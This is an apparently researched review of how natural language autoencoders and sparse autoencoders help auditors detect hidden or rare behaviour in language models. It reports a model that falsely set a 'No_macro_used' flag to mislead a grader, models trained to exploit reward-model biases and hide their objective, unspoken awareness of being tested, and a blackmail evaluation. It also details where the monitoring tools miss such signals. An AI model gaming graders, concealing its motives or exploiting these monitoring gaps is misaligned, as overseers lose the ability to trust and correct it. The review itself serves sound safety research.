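Denamganaï's own experiment separates two abilities that explained variance does not distinguish. The first is identification, which means matching a description to the activation it belongs to, and the second is discrimination, which means telling a true description of an activation from a false description of the same activation.

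The experiment used activations from near the end of 40 real conversations with chatbots. The reconstructor turned each candidate account into a vector, and the test selected the account whose vector made the smallest angle with the real activation. This should favour the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and a human overseer cannot compare an account with the activation directly.

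The judge compared each conversation's account with eight accounts of other conversations, and preferred the conversation's own account in all 320 comparisons. Then another model altered a single claim in each account, for example by changing a user's interest in trademark compliance to copyright compliance. The judge preferred the original to the altered version only 60.2 per cent of the time across 35 conversations (standard error 6.7 percentage points). The 95 per cent interval runs from 47 to 73 per cent, so the judge may have done no better than guessing.

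The angles show why. The reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Substituting another conversation's account added 23.86 degrees to this error, but altering one claim added only 0.06. NLA training scales every activation to length 1, so we can convert an angle θ to a squared error:

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2(1 − cos θ)

Going from 22 to 22.06 degrees raises the squared error by about half a per cent, from about 0.1456 to 0.1464. A light rewording that kept every claim added 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as the false claim did. So during training, the penalty for one false claim would be tiny compared with the effect of ordinary changes in wording.

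The 60.2 per cent figure may be too low. Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's original account is true, but many of its claims are probably false. If the original claim was false, the judge had to choose between two false claims with no reason to prefer either, which would pull the result towards 50 per cent. The experiment also covered only one NLA and only claims about the conversation, which an overseer can check by reading the transcript. It did not test claims about what the model intended, because nobody knows the right answers.

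Šekrst and Geld argue on conceptual grounds that claims about intentions have the same problem. They imagine a description with two claims, that the activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The first claim identifies the activation and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second characterises what the activation does, and deleting it or replacing it with a false account of the model's purpose might hardly change the reconstruction.

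Šekrst and Geld accept that a characterising phrase can affect the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description and reconstructed a vector from each version, the difference between the two vectors was enough to change Claude's choices. Šekrst and Geld reply that such words improve the score only through their effect on the vector.

Their conclusion that the score is "completely insensitive" to the characterising half is too strong. If concealment accounts for a large part of an activation, a description that mentions concealment will produce a better reconstruction than one that gives an innocent motive. The score increases when a description correctly states what the activation contains, in proportion to that content's share of the activation's squared length. But finding out whether the model acts on that content takes an experiment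 on the model.

### What follows for rare behaviour

In the logging-tool conversation, an NLA might describe an agent debugging a server, a missing log file, an apology to the user and an expectation that the next word will be "broken". That description would easily distinguish the activation from thousands of others. If it also said the tool was already broken when the model had disabled it, that one mistake might raise the reconstruction error by less than 1 per cent. The verbalizer's training has also included far more genuine reports of broken tools than cases of sabotage. The description could therefore repeat the model's cover story.

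This is an inference, because none of the studies described so far varies how common a concept is to test whether NLAs describe rare concepts less accurately than common ones. A direct test, which nobody appears to have published, would train several NLAs on texts that differ only in how often a chosen concept appears, add the concept's direction to some activations, and count how often the descriptions mention it.

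The closest comparison is *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, in which Chalnev (2026) applied a similar, independently developed method to Qwen3-8B. After training on English text alone, a judge who read the descriptions identified the language of a text correctly 50.7 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Adding multilingual text to the training data raised this to 78.5 per cent. A linear probe on the same activations scored 99.5 per cent, so the activations did contain the information.

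That is good evidence that free text can omit a prominent property that seldom or never varied in training. But it compares only two training sets, and the language of a passage is very different from a brief decision to deceive. It also doesn't show how many examples a verbalizer needs.

Chalnev's descriptions also tended to replace specific facts with typical ones. A story about Alice giving away apples became one about Sarah giving away marbles. On sums with two-digit answers, the descriptions never gave the right answer in 50 attempts, though a probe could read its first digit perfectly. They mostly mentioned numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the sum was. If a verbalizer treats unusual motives the same way, it will tend to report ordinary ones instead. But these were early results from a simpler system, and larger NLAs may do better.

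Longer training does not always help. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B. Every test score rose over the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about how the model had solved a maths problem and when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information contributes too little to reconstruction, so other content displaces it. We would expect the same of faint features, whether they are rare or common.

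Other abilities kept improving for most of the run, including naming a secret word a model had learned to conceal and naming a concept the researchers had added to the activations. A developer therefore can't choose a stopping point from explained variance alone, and the best stopping point for one behaviour may be bad for another.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding true claims about the text. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims but became vague and hedged. Adding the reward only for a final 50 steps worked better. Accuracy rose substantially, and the only notable drawback was that the descriptions mentioned added concepts less often. One possible reason is that an added concept is present in the activation but absent from the text, so a verbalizer that has learned to match the text will tend to leave it out. A concealed motive is also absent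 from the text, so the added reward might make an NLA more accurate on ordinary passages but worse at revealing concealed motives, which is what overseers most want it to do.

Running NLAs takes a lot of compute, so Bazzani and Mossing tested averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. The effect depended on how long the signal lasted. When a model had invented a fact, the descriptions revealed this more often as the averaging window grew, until the window extended beyond the invented passage. The secret word was easiest to recover from the first token of the model's reply and became steadily harder to recover as the window widened. Averaging would probably also weaken the signal of a decision that shows up on a single token.

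### The case for free text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that natural language can express far more than a fixed dictionary. A verbalizer already has words for sabotage, log files and concealment, and it can combine them in ways absent from its training data. It starts as a copy of the model under study, so it also has knowledge that the NLA's training text may lack. In one of Anthropic's audits, an NLA reported a concept that an SAE trained on the same generic text did not.

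*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this view. The paper used 12 model organisms, made by training four open models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) had been trained only on the original models, yet the secret word appeared in their descriptions at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions.

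Torrielli and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the verbalizer was guessing from the surrounding text. They looked at positions where the text was identical for all three secret words and contained none of them. The model's own secret word appeared in the descriptions at 12 to 25 per cent of these positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. Guessing from the surrounding text is a known problem with activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of their apparent successes to paraphrasing nearby text.

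In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) got a similar result by subtracting the original model's activations from the altered model's and describing the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of their model organisms.

These results weaken the case that NLAs miss whatever is unusual. They are most relevant to rare behaviours built from familiar concepts, such as lying about a log file, because the secret words are also familiar concepts in an unfamiliar context. They are weaker evidence about concepts that are themselves rare, since "moon", "ship" and "snow" are common in ordinary text.

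The model organisms also conceal their word for the whole conversation, which gives an overseer many chances to catch it. Suppose that each token's description has an independent 14 per cent chance of revealing a decision to bypass a safeguard. An overseer who reads every description would have a 78 per cent chance of finding a decision that lasts ten tokens, but only a 14 per cent chance if it lasts one. On three of the four data sets that Torrielli and colleagues studied, between 70 and 99 per cent of positions produced a description that did not mention the threat, so descriptions of other tokens may not help much.

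A large vocabulary also doesn't help if the verbalizer cannot put the information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Such a model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model might have the same limitation. They consider this speculative and have not seen it cause problems in their audits.

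## Audits of models with hidden or unspoken behaviour

In an alignment audit, an auditor investigates a model without knowing what, if anything, is wrong with it. Researchers test auditing tools by training a flaw into a model and counting how often auditors with each tool find it. These tests are closer to real oversight than the benchmarks described so far, because the auditor has no labelled examples and must recognise the problem from the summary alone.

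### The model with a hidden objective

Developers often train chatbots against a reward model, a second network that scores replies in place of human raters. If the reward model has a bias, such as overrating long answers, the chatbot can learn to exploit it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit such biases and to hide that it was doing so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a model trained in two stages. The model first continued pretraining on a corpus that included made-up documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. This fictional paper lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, from liking chocolate in recipes to disliking advice to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases in its replies without admitting why.

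The other five biases help show whether such a model has learned a general objective or only a collection of habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and found that it also exploited biases it had only read about. One of the fictional biases is a severe penalty for admitting that training flaws might affect a model's behaviour, so concealment is part of the objective. The researchers had Claude devise conversations to extract a confession, then trained the model to prefer replies that did not reveal the secret. Confessions fell almost to zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret.

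To win the auditing game, an auditor must find the root cause of the model's odd habits, not just list them. The root cause is that the model has learned that these habits exploit documented errors in reward models.

### Summaries trained with and without the planted documents

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues describe an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won the auditing game 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. The agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies and pooled the findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Four independent attempts at the original 13 per cent rate would have about the same chance of at least one win.

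Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the planted documents. This is the most direct evidence so far that a summary can miss something important because that information was absent from its training data. The theory predicts this result, but the comparison tested only one concept, with the documents either present or absent, so it doesn't show how many documents an SAE would need.

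Even the successful SAE may have worked mainly as an indirect way to search the training data. An auditor who looks up the texts that most strongly activate an entry will find the planted documents, but could also find them by searching the data directly. In a transcript that Anthropic released, an agent searched the data directly and found the fictional study on turn 126, without using an SAE. It continued for another 650 turns and reported 139 supposed behaviours, well over twice the number of planted biases.

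Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore set a harder test. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text, at the same layer, and gave them to agents that could not search the model's training data. Anthropic reports that agents with the NLA found the root cause 12 to 15 per cent of the time, while agents without it did so less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In the agents' reports, the SAE evidence pointed to individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not to the idea of reward-model bias. Chocolate and recipes are common in generic text, so we would expect this if frequency decides which concepts get an entry in the SAE's dictionary.

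In a typical successful audit, the agent triggered one of the odd habits and then read the NLA's descriptions across the reply. Some descriptions labelled the habit an instance of known reward-model biases, most often at the token that introduces the assistant's turn.

We can't compare these win rates with the earlier 13 per cent, because the auditor was a different model with different software and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had widened the marking scheme to give credit for evidence from the audited model's internals. The same scheme applied to the agents with SAEs, so the comparison within the experiment is fair. Still, at least 85 per cent of the investigations with an NLA failed.

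When agents had access to training data, the NLA's benefit depended on which data they could search. Agents that could search only the pretraining corpus often found the planted documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit. Agents that could also search the fine-tuning data did worse, because they expected the flaw to come from fine-tuning and looked mainly there. The NLA did help in that condition.

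### A generic SAE that may have kept the concept

Sheshadri and colleagues found some evidence that a generic SAE can detect the hidden objective. They used an SAE trained on ordinary chats with the original Llama model, which had never seen the planted documents. They summed each entry's activation at the assistant token over many prompts and examined the 20 entries with the highest totals.

One of these entries was active where the model exploited a bias, for example by quoting a country's population, adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. It was also active on mentions of the Oxford study in the planted documents. The altered model seems to have linked these habits to the text about reward models it was trained on, and the link was visible in the SAE.

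An auditor might not have recognised it, though. In the original model, the same entry responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and to some text about machine learning. An automatic label based on that text would probably be "technical content". Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and say they are unsure whether the entry would have helped an auditing team.

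So the generic SAE in Anthropic's experiment may also have kept some information about the objective, spread over entries with misleading labels. Training a probe on that SAE's entries would help settle this. The outcome would be much the same either way for an auditor who only reads labels.

### Why the NLA succeeded, and where it failed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the NLA succeeded because of its starting weights. Its two language models began as copies of the audited model, which had been trained on the planted documents. The NLA could therefore use knowledge that its own training text didn't contain, while an SAE has to learn its whole dictionary from its training data.

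This is plausible, but an NLA differs from an SAE in more than its starting weights. A cleaner test would be to train an NLA starting from the ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5 and apply it to the altered model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered the secret words of most of their altered models with NLAs trained only on the unaltered ones, so this one might find something too. But their unaltered models could already use the word "moon", whereas the ordinary Haiku was never trained on text about the Oxford study.

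A verbalizer initialized from the audited model might also mention the study because it inherited information about it from that model, whether or not the activation represents the study. This would be fine for an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, but it would mislead a monitor that has to determine whether the objective is active in a particular conversation.

Results from another layer are evidence against the verbalizer simply reciting memorized information. The successful NLA was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but never reward models. If the verbalizer had only been reciting, the choice of layer should have made little difference.

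This is a serious limitation for auditors, though. One who read the usual layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, would have missed the root cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew which layer to read because other researchers had already studied the model. Nobody has that advantage with a newly trained model, and training a separate NLA for every layer would be very expensive.

The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found. It mostly helped them connect a habit they had already seen to the underlying objective. It probably would not have made a habit that appeared in one conversation in a million any easier to find.

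### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic has also used NLAs on models it was about to release, in which nobody had planted a flaw. One concern was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would with real users, and may do so without mentioning its suspicion.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA's descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested. They counted the model as aware in a transcript if at least one description referred to a test. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97 per cent of them.

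By this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate was 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. Anthropic puts the rate at under 1 per cent on real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. Two of 50 internal coding sessions were also flagged as showing awareness, but both were about designing evaluations.

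The signal could be sparse within each transcript. If all the SWE-bench transcripts were alike and their tokens independent, a rate of 26 per cent would mean that only about 0.6 per cent of tokens had descriptions that mentioned a test. An NLA can therefore pick up something that appears on few tokens. But benchmarks are familiar to the model, and awareness of being tested was common across transcripts.

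Nobody can check directly whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change that belief and see whether the measured awareness changed too. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried, although some differences were small enough to be noise. This is weak evidence, because an NLA that only described the style of the prompt would produce the same result. They also kept the prompts the same and added a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations, or subtracted it. Measured awareness rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations. This shows that the NLA can report this content when it is present, but not how often it fails to.

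### The blackmail evaluation

The blackmail evaluation gives some indication of how often NLA descriptions fail, because the model sometimes openly said it suspected a test. In this simulated scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and the evaluation tests whether it will use the affair to blackmail him. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning a test, but an NLA description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

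Over the whole evaluation, however, the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness than the model expressed in writing, so an overseer would have learned more about that awareness from the transcripts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that sampling was responsible. Each reply ran to several thousand tokens and the stated suspicion took up only a small part, so a random sample of 50 tokens could easily miss it. Reading more tokens would make a miss less likely.

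But they also found that descriptions of the tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it. This omission is harder to explain, and reading the description of every token might not fix it. The model may have represented the suspicion at a different layer, or the descriptions may have had room only for more prominent content, such as the wording of the sentence in progress. So if a description doesn't mention a test, an overseer can't take that as evidence that the model didn't suspect one.

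### Explaining behaviour that someone has already noticed

Auditors had more success in other pre-release cases, mostly when they began with a suspicious transcript. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, a user's message mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne".

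Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in four other transcripts, each involving a different language. The pattern led them to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The fault was accidental and the NLA gave a useful lead, but the odd replies had already drawn attention to the problem.

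In a training task for Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions forbade macros, which are short commands that stand for longer code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script that set "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how a grader would check the work and meant the line to mislead the grader. None of this appeared in its written reasoning. A careful reader of the script could have found the macro and the false statement, but not the motive, for which the descriptions provided evidence.

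Auditors need a way to choose which transcripts to examine, because an NLA generates about 500 tokens per activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The Claude-based investigator that Anthropic used on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could reveal a problem nobody had noticed in the model's behaviour, but only in transcripts someone had selected for it.

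### A persona feature that gave early warning

OpenAI researchers had more success with an SAE trained on generic data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied models that become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In one case, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

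They trained an SAE with 2.1 million entries on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, without using the fine-tuned models. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the entries by how much their average activation had increased. For each of the top 1,000, they added the entry's direction to the original model's activations to see whether this made the model misbehave.

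The most influential entry activated on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and suppressing it made the altered models behave better. Its average activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

This entry's activation rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, whereas the misalignment score on the behavioural test rose above zero only when at least 25 per cent of the health advice, or 75 per cent of the code, was bad. The entry was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

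A summary that lost everything unusual could not have done this. The likely explanation is that the concept behind the new misbehaviour was common. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to ordinary web documents, many of them stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account by extracting the relevant directions before training any misaligned model.

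Comparing averages also helped. Fine-tuning changed how the model processed all sorts of prompts, so 44 prompts were enough to reveal the shift, and sometimes one was. An overseer can detect a rare misbehaviour this way if the disposition behind it is active on ordinary prompts. But if the relevant computation occurs on only one input in a million, a small set of ordinary prompts will almost certainly not trigger it.

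Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was fairly easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, it was simple to provoke, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. They also ranked entries using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona and three entries for sarcasm still came in the top 100, but whoever read the list would have had to recognise them as dangerous.

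### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Training on a narrow topic can change a model's activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 passages of web text through models before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens. To interpret these averages, they converted them into related words and added them to the model's activations while it generated text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and adding the averages made the model bring recipes into replies to unrelated prompts.

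They gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out what 33 model organisms had learned. It identified the general topic or aim for 91 per cent of them. The best agent without access to the activations did so for 39 per cent, even though it could ask ten times as many questions. The agent with access got the details right for 30 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the agent without.

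Averaging helped the overseer here. The fine-tuned model added nearly the same vector to its activations whatever the text, and averaging over thousands of passages removed everything else. Comparing the two models' means recovers this vector, which PCA would discard.

Minder and colleagues think the constant vector is a kind of overfitting. All the fine-tuning examples shared a topic, so representing that topic all the time reduced the training loss. When they removed the vector, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two of the three models they tested did better on ordinary text.

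The traces faded quickly when the training was less narrow. Adding one passage of unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples made them much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average score was above the level for identifying the topic. The Llama model also learned the false facts less well when unrelated text was mixed in, but the Qwen and Gemma models mostly still learned them. A model can therefore hold the planted belief without the trace that would reveal it. Ordinary chat training, which covers a wide range of topics, left little or no detectable trace.

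### Describing the difference in words

Blasi Núñez and colleagues used NLAs to read the same kind of difference, mainly in models trained to conceal a secret word. The word appeared most reliably in descriptions of tokens before the user's message. Activations at these tokens cannot depend on what the user writes, so an auditor doesn't need a special question to provoke the behaviour. This also means the trained flaw was active from the start of every conversation.

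At a given position, the descriptions tended to reveal either the secret word or that the model was hiding something, but seldom both. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that one concept crowds the other out of a short description. They gave the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B extra training that rewarded it for naming the word. The share of its descriptions that did so rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent on models it had not seen, but it mentioned concealment less often. This would make it less useful to an overseer looking for deception, even though it had improved on the measure it was trained for.

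The NLAs did less well on three models with emergent misalignment. On a scale from 1 to 5, auditors using them scored 2.67 on average, compared with 3.55 for those using Minder and colleagues' method and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. The NLAs' descriptions usually began with the style of the text, for example "blog-style article tone". Some also mentioned the subject of the harmful training, but only in passing, and the agent reading them took the repeated remarks about style to be the main finding.

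An NLA can also become outdated. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model but was unusable on a version given extensive further training on code. A developer who trains a model heavily after building its NLA may need to retrain the NLA.

### How far planted flaws resemble rare natural ones

Most of the planted flaws in these studies appeared often. The model with the hidden objective had dozens of habits that an auditor could provoke with ordinary requests, and the models with a secret word hid it in every conversation. These flaws were rare only in that the summary's training data lacked examples of them. None of the experiments tested a computation that occurs on one input in a million, so we can't infer from them how often a summary would miss one.

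Auditors also had help that they would lack in practice. They knew there was something to find. Methods that compare versions of a model needed one from before the flaw appeared, which may not exist if the flaw developed gradually during pretraining. Anthropic cautions that implanted behaviours may be unrepresentative of those in real models. Its agent for writing behavioural tests succeeded in 88 per cent of runs, but its failures were mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours.

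In some respects the planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. Developers don't normally train a model to resist questions about its faults, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. Natural misbehaviour may also draw on common concepts such as villainy or cheating, so a generic SAE would probably have a better chance of showing an ordinary lie than a belief about the fictional Oxford study.

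The two experiments that diluted the flawed training data give a rough idea of how detection changes as planted flaws become less artificial. Wang and colleagues could still detect the toxic persona when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, but they were checking a single entry that they already knew to be important. Minder and colleagues' agents had to work out an unknown topic, and they failed once half of the data was unrelated. The studies used different models and diluted the data in different ways, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that overseers can use weaker signals when they know what to look for.

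Anthropic's pre-release cases avoid the problem of artificial flaws, but we can't calculate a miss rate because there is no list of everything the auditors should have found. In the blackmail evaluation, we can partly check the NLA against the suspicions the model wrote down, and the NLA missed awareness that the model had stated.

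## Evidence from dimensionality reduction and model compression in other fields

Researchers in other fields can often count what a compressed version loses because they know what it should contain, whereas nobody has a full list of what auditors should find in a new language model. For example, doctors have already diagnosed the rare disease on an X-ray, and a bank knows which payments turned out to be fraudulent. Researchers have counted these losses for two-dimensional maps of data, samples of large data sets, and neural networks with many of their weights removed, though none of these works quite like a summary of activations.

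### Maps that hide outliers

Two popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, turn high-dimensional data into a flat map with one dot per data point. t-SNE first works out who is whose neighbour. For point i, every other point j gets a weight proportional to

exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

and these weights add up to 1. The method adjusts σᵢ until every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, so an isolated point looks further afield for them. On the map, each pair of dots gets a weight proportional to 1/(1 + squared distance), and t-SNE moves the dots until the two sets of weights agree as closely as possible. UMAP starts from a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, and arranges the dots so that linked ones end up close together.

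Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, tested t-SNE and UMAP maps of gene activity in individual cells. They listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data and again on the map. On average, the two lists had fewer than 14 cells in common (a Jaccard distance above 0.7). The maps also distorted the relations between cell types. Their rankings of which types lay closest to which had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the rankings in the full data. Chari and Pachter also trained a network to arrange the cells in the shape of an elephant, and this arrangement preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

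Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that distances are the wrong thing to check. On t-SNE and UMAP maps, a cell's neighbours identified its type correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. The figure was less than 62 per cent for both the elephant-shaped map and a map of the first two principal components. Both sides can be right, because a map may replace a cell's exact neighbours with other cells of the same type. But the 90 per cent is an average over cells, so if a type made up one cell in 10,000, a map could scatter it completely and the score would fall by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

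*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that no finished t-SNE map can show an extreme outlier, however far a rare item lies from the rest of the original data. An outlier's weights in the original data add up to 1 at any distance, but its weights on the map shrink with distance, so a very distant dot has too little weight and the method pulls it back. For large data sets, the gap between one dot and the rest can be at most about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest. In the paper's experiments, the gap seldom exceeded 0.2 times the diameter, and some outliers landed among the other dots.

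Bergam and colleagues tested t-SNE and PCA on 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. All 50 were outliers in the original 30 dimensions. t-SNE mixed them in with the legitimate records, while PCA kept most of them separate. They also represented 2,225 news articles as vectors from a language model and added 1,100 distant outliers. The topics on the t-SNE map stayed as distinct as before, although a third of the points were now outliers.

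The scaling of the weights also explains how t-SNE exaggerates clusters. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies all of point i's weights by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), and this factor cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Therefore, data with barely separated clusters can produce exactly the same map as data with well-separated ones. The proofs cover only t-SNE, but small experiments suggest UMAP exaggerates clusters too.

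These results are a good reason not to look for strange activations on a t-SNE plot, but they are poor evidence that summaries lose whatever is infrequent. t-SNE gives every point the same total weight, and it hides outliers because it discards how far away they are. PCA does give more weight to what is frequent, but it handled the frauds better because they were far from the rest of the data. Its task was also easier than an overseer's would be, since frauds made up 1 per cent of the sample, compared with 0.17 per cent of the full data set, and an overseer may be looking for one case in a million.

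Biologists usually reduce their data on cells to a few dozen principal components before drawing a map, and Chari and Pachter found that many of the cells' neighbours had already changed at that stage, particularly in large data sets. This finding is more directly relevant to monitoring, because an overseer might plausibly read a summary of fifty principal components.

### Sampling evenly over the space

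Data sets of cells have grown so large that biologists often analyse only a sample. Suppose a common type has 1,000 cells and a rare type has 10. A random 10 per cent sample contains one rare cell on average, but has a 35 per cent chance of containing none. A 1 per cent sample has a 90 per cent chance of containing none.

In 2019 Hie and colleagues at MIT introduced an alternative called geometric sketching. According to MIT News' *New approach could accelerate efforts to catalog vast numbers of cells*, the method covers the occupied parts of the data space with boxes of equal size and gives each box the same weight, whether it contains one cell or 1,000. Cell types that are equally varied fill similar volumes, so the sample includes similar numbers of each. It might keep 10 cells from a cluster of 100 and 8 from a cluster of 10.

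In a test on about 250,000 cells from umbilical cords, two subsets of a rare immune cell, one inflammatory and the other anti-inflammatory, formed separate clusters in the sketch but a single cluster in samples drawn by the other methods. This is only one data set, but it shows that a rare distinction can be clear in the data and still be lost because of the sampling method.

*Benchmarking sketching methods on spatial transcriptomics data* (2025) describes how, when a sample contains too many cells of a common type, clustering tends to split that type into several spurious groups and merge rare types into broader ones. SAEs similarly split common concepts over several entries and blend rare ones. The benchmark also found that existing methods spread the sample over patterns of gene activity but ignore where each cell sits in the tissue, so a sample that is even across gene activity can still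 distort the picture of the tissue.

A developer could apply the same idea to activations by training an SAE on a sample spread evenly over activation space instead of on every token equally. This would in effect make a rare feature more frequent in the training data, but it helps only if activations with that feature fall in an unusual part of the space. The activations for a lie about a broken log file may be close to those for honest remarks about broken log files, in which case this sampling would not help. The later methods that *SKIM* (2026) lists also rely on distances between cells, so they would share this limitation.

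In a space of thousands of dimensions, nearly every activation would have a box to itself, so choosing boxes at random would be the same as choosing activations at random. Sketching methods therefore usually work in a space with fewer dimensions. If PCA produces that space and drops the rare feature, sampling cannot recover it.

### Pruned networks and rare diseases

Developers also compress the model itself. Pruning sets many of a network's weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run, and often barely changes its average accuracy. The finding that accuracy falls unevenly goes back to Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested whether each class had lost more or less accuracy than average.

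| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes that differed significantly from the average change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

The significance threshold was 0.05, so about 50 classes would differ by chance. The 68 classes that differed at 30 per cent pruning are therefore weak evidence of a real effect, but the larger counts are far above what chance would produce. Some classes did better than average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains. Average accuracy was a poor guide to how many classes changed. Storing the weights as 8-bit whole numbers gave the same accuracy as 30 per cent pruning, but 119 classes differed significantly instead of 68.

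Hooker and colleagues then looked at individual images. Removing 90 per cent of the weights changed the networks' most common label for about 10 per cent of the test images. These images were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified only 40 per cent of them correctly, compared with 77 per cent of all test images. When 85 people examined a sample, they found the official label wrong or inadequate for 20 per cent of the affected images and 9 per cent of the others. About 44 per cent of the affected images, compared with 9 per cent of the others, required telling apart very similar things, such as a rock crab and a fiddler crab.

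Hooker and colleagues describe this as damage to the long tail of infrequent instances. Their evidence is stronger for damage to difficult and ambiguous instances than to rare ones, since a small change to a network can easily change a close decision.

Medical images allow a more direct test of how pruning affects rare classes. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, used chest X-rays in 20 classes and photographs of skin lesions in eight. The most common X-ray class, "no finding", had 44,625 training images, and the rarest disease had 88. They pruned two kinds of network by four methods, removing up to 95 per cent of the weights. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks real cases of a disease above other images.

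Rarer classes generally needed less pruning than common ones to lose a fifth of their average precision, and they had lost more by the time 95 per cent of the weights were removed. This held for all four pruning methods, though some classes were exceptions. The method that did the least damage keeps the weights that most affect the training loss, but it also had the advantage of further training after pruning, which two of the other methods did not get.

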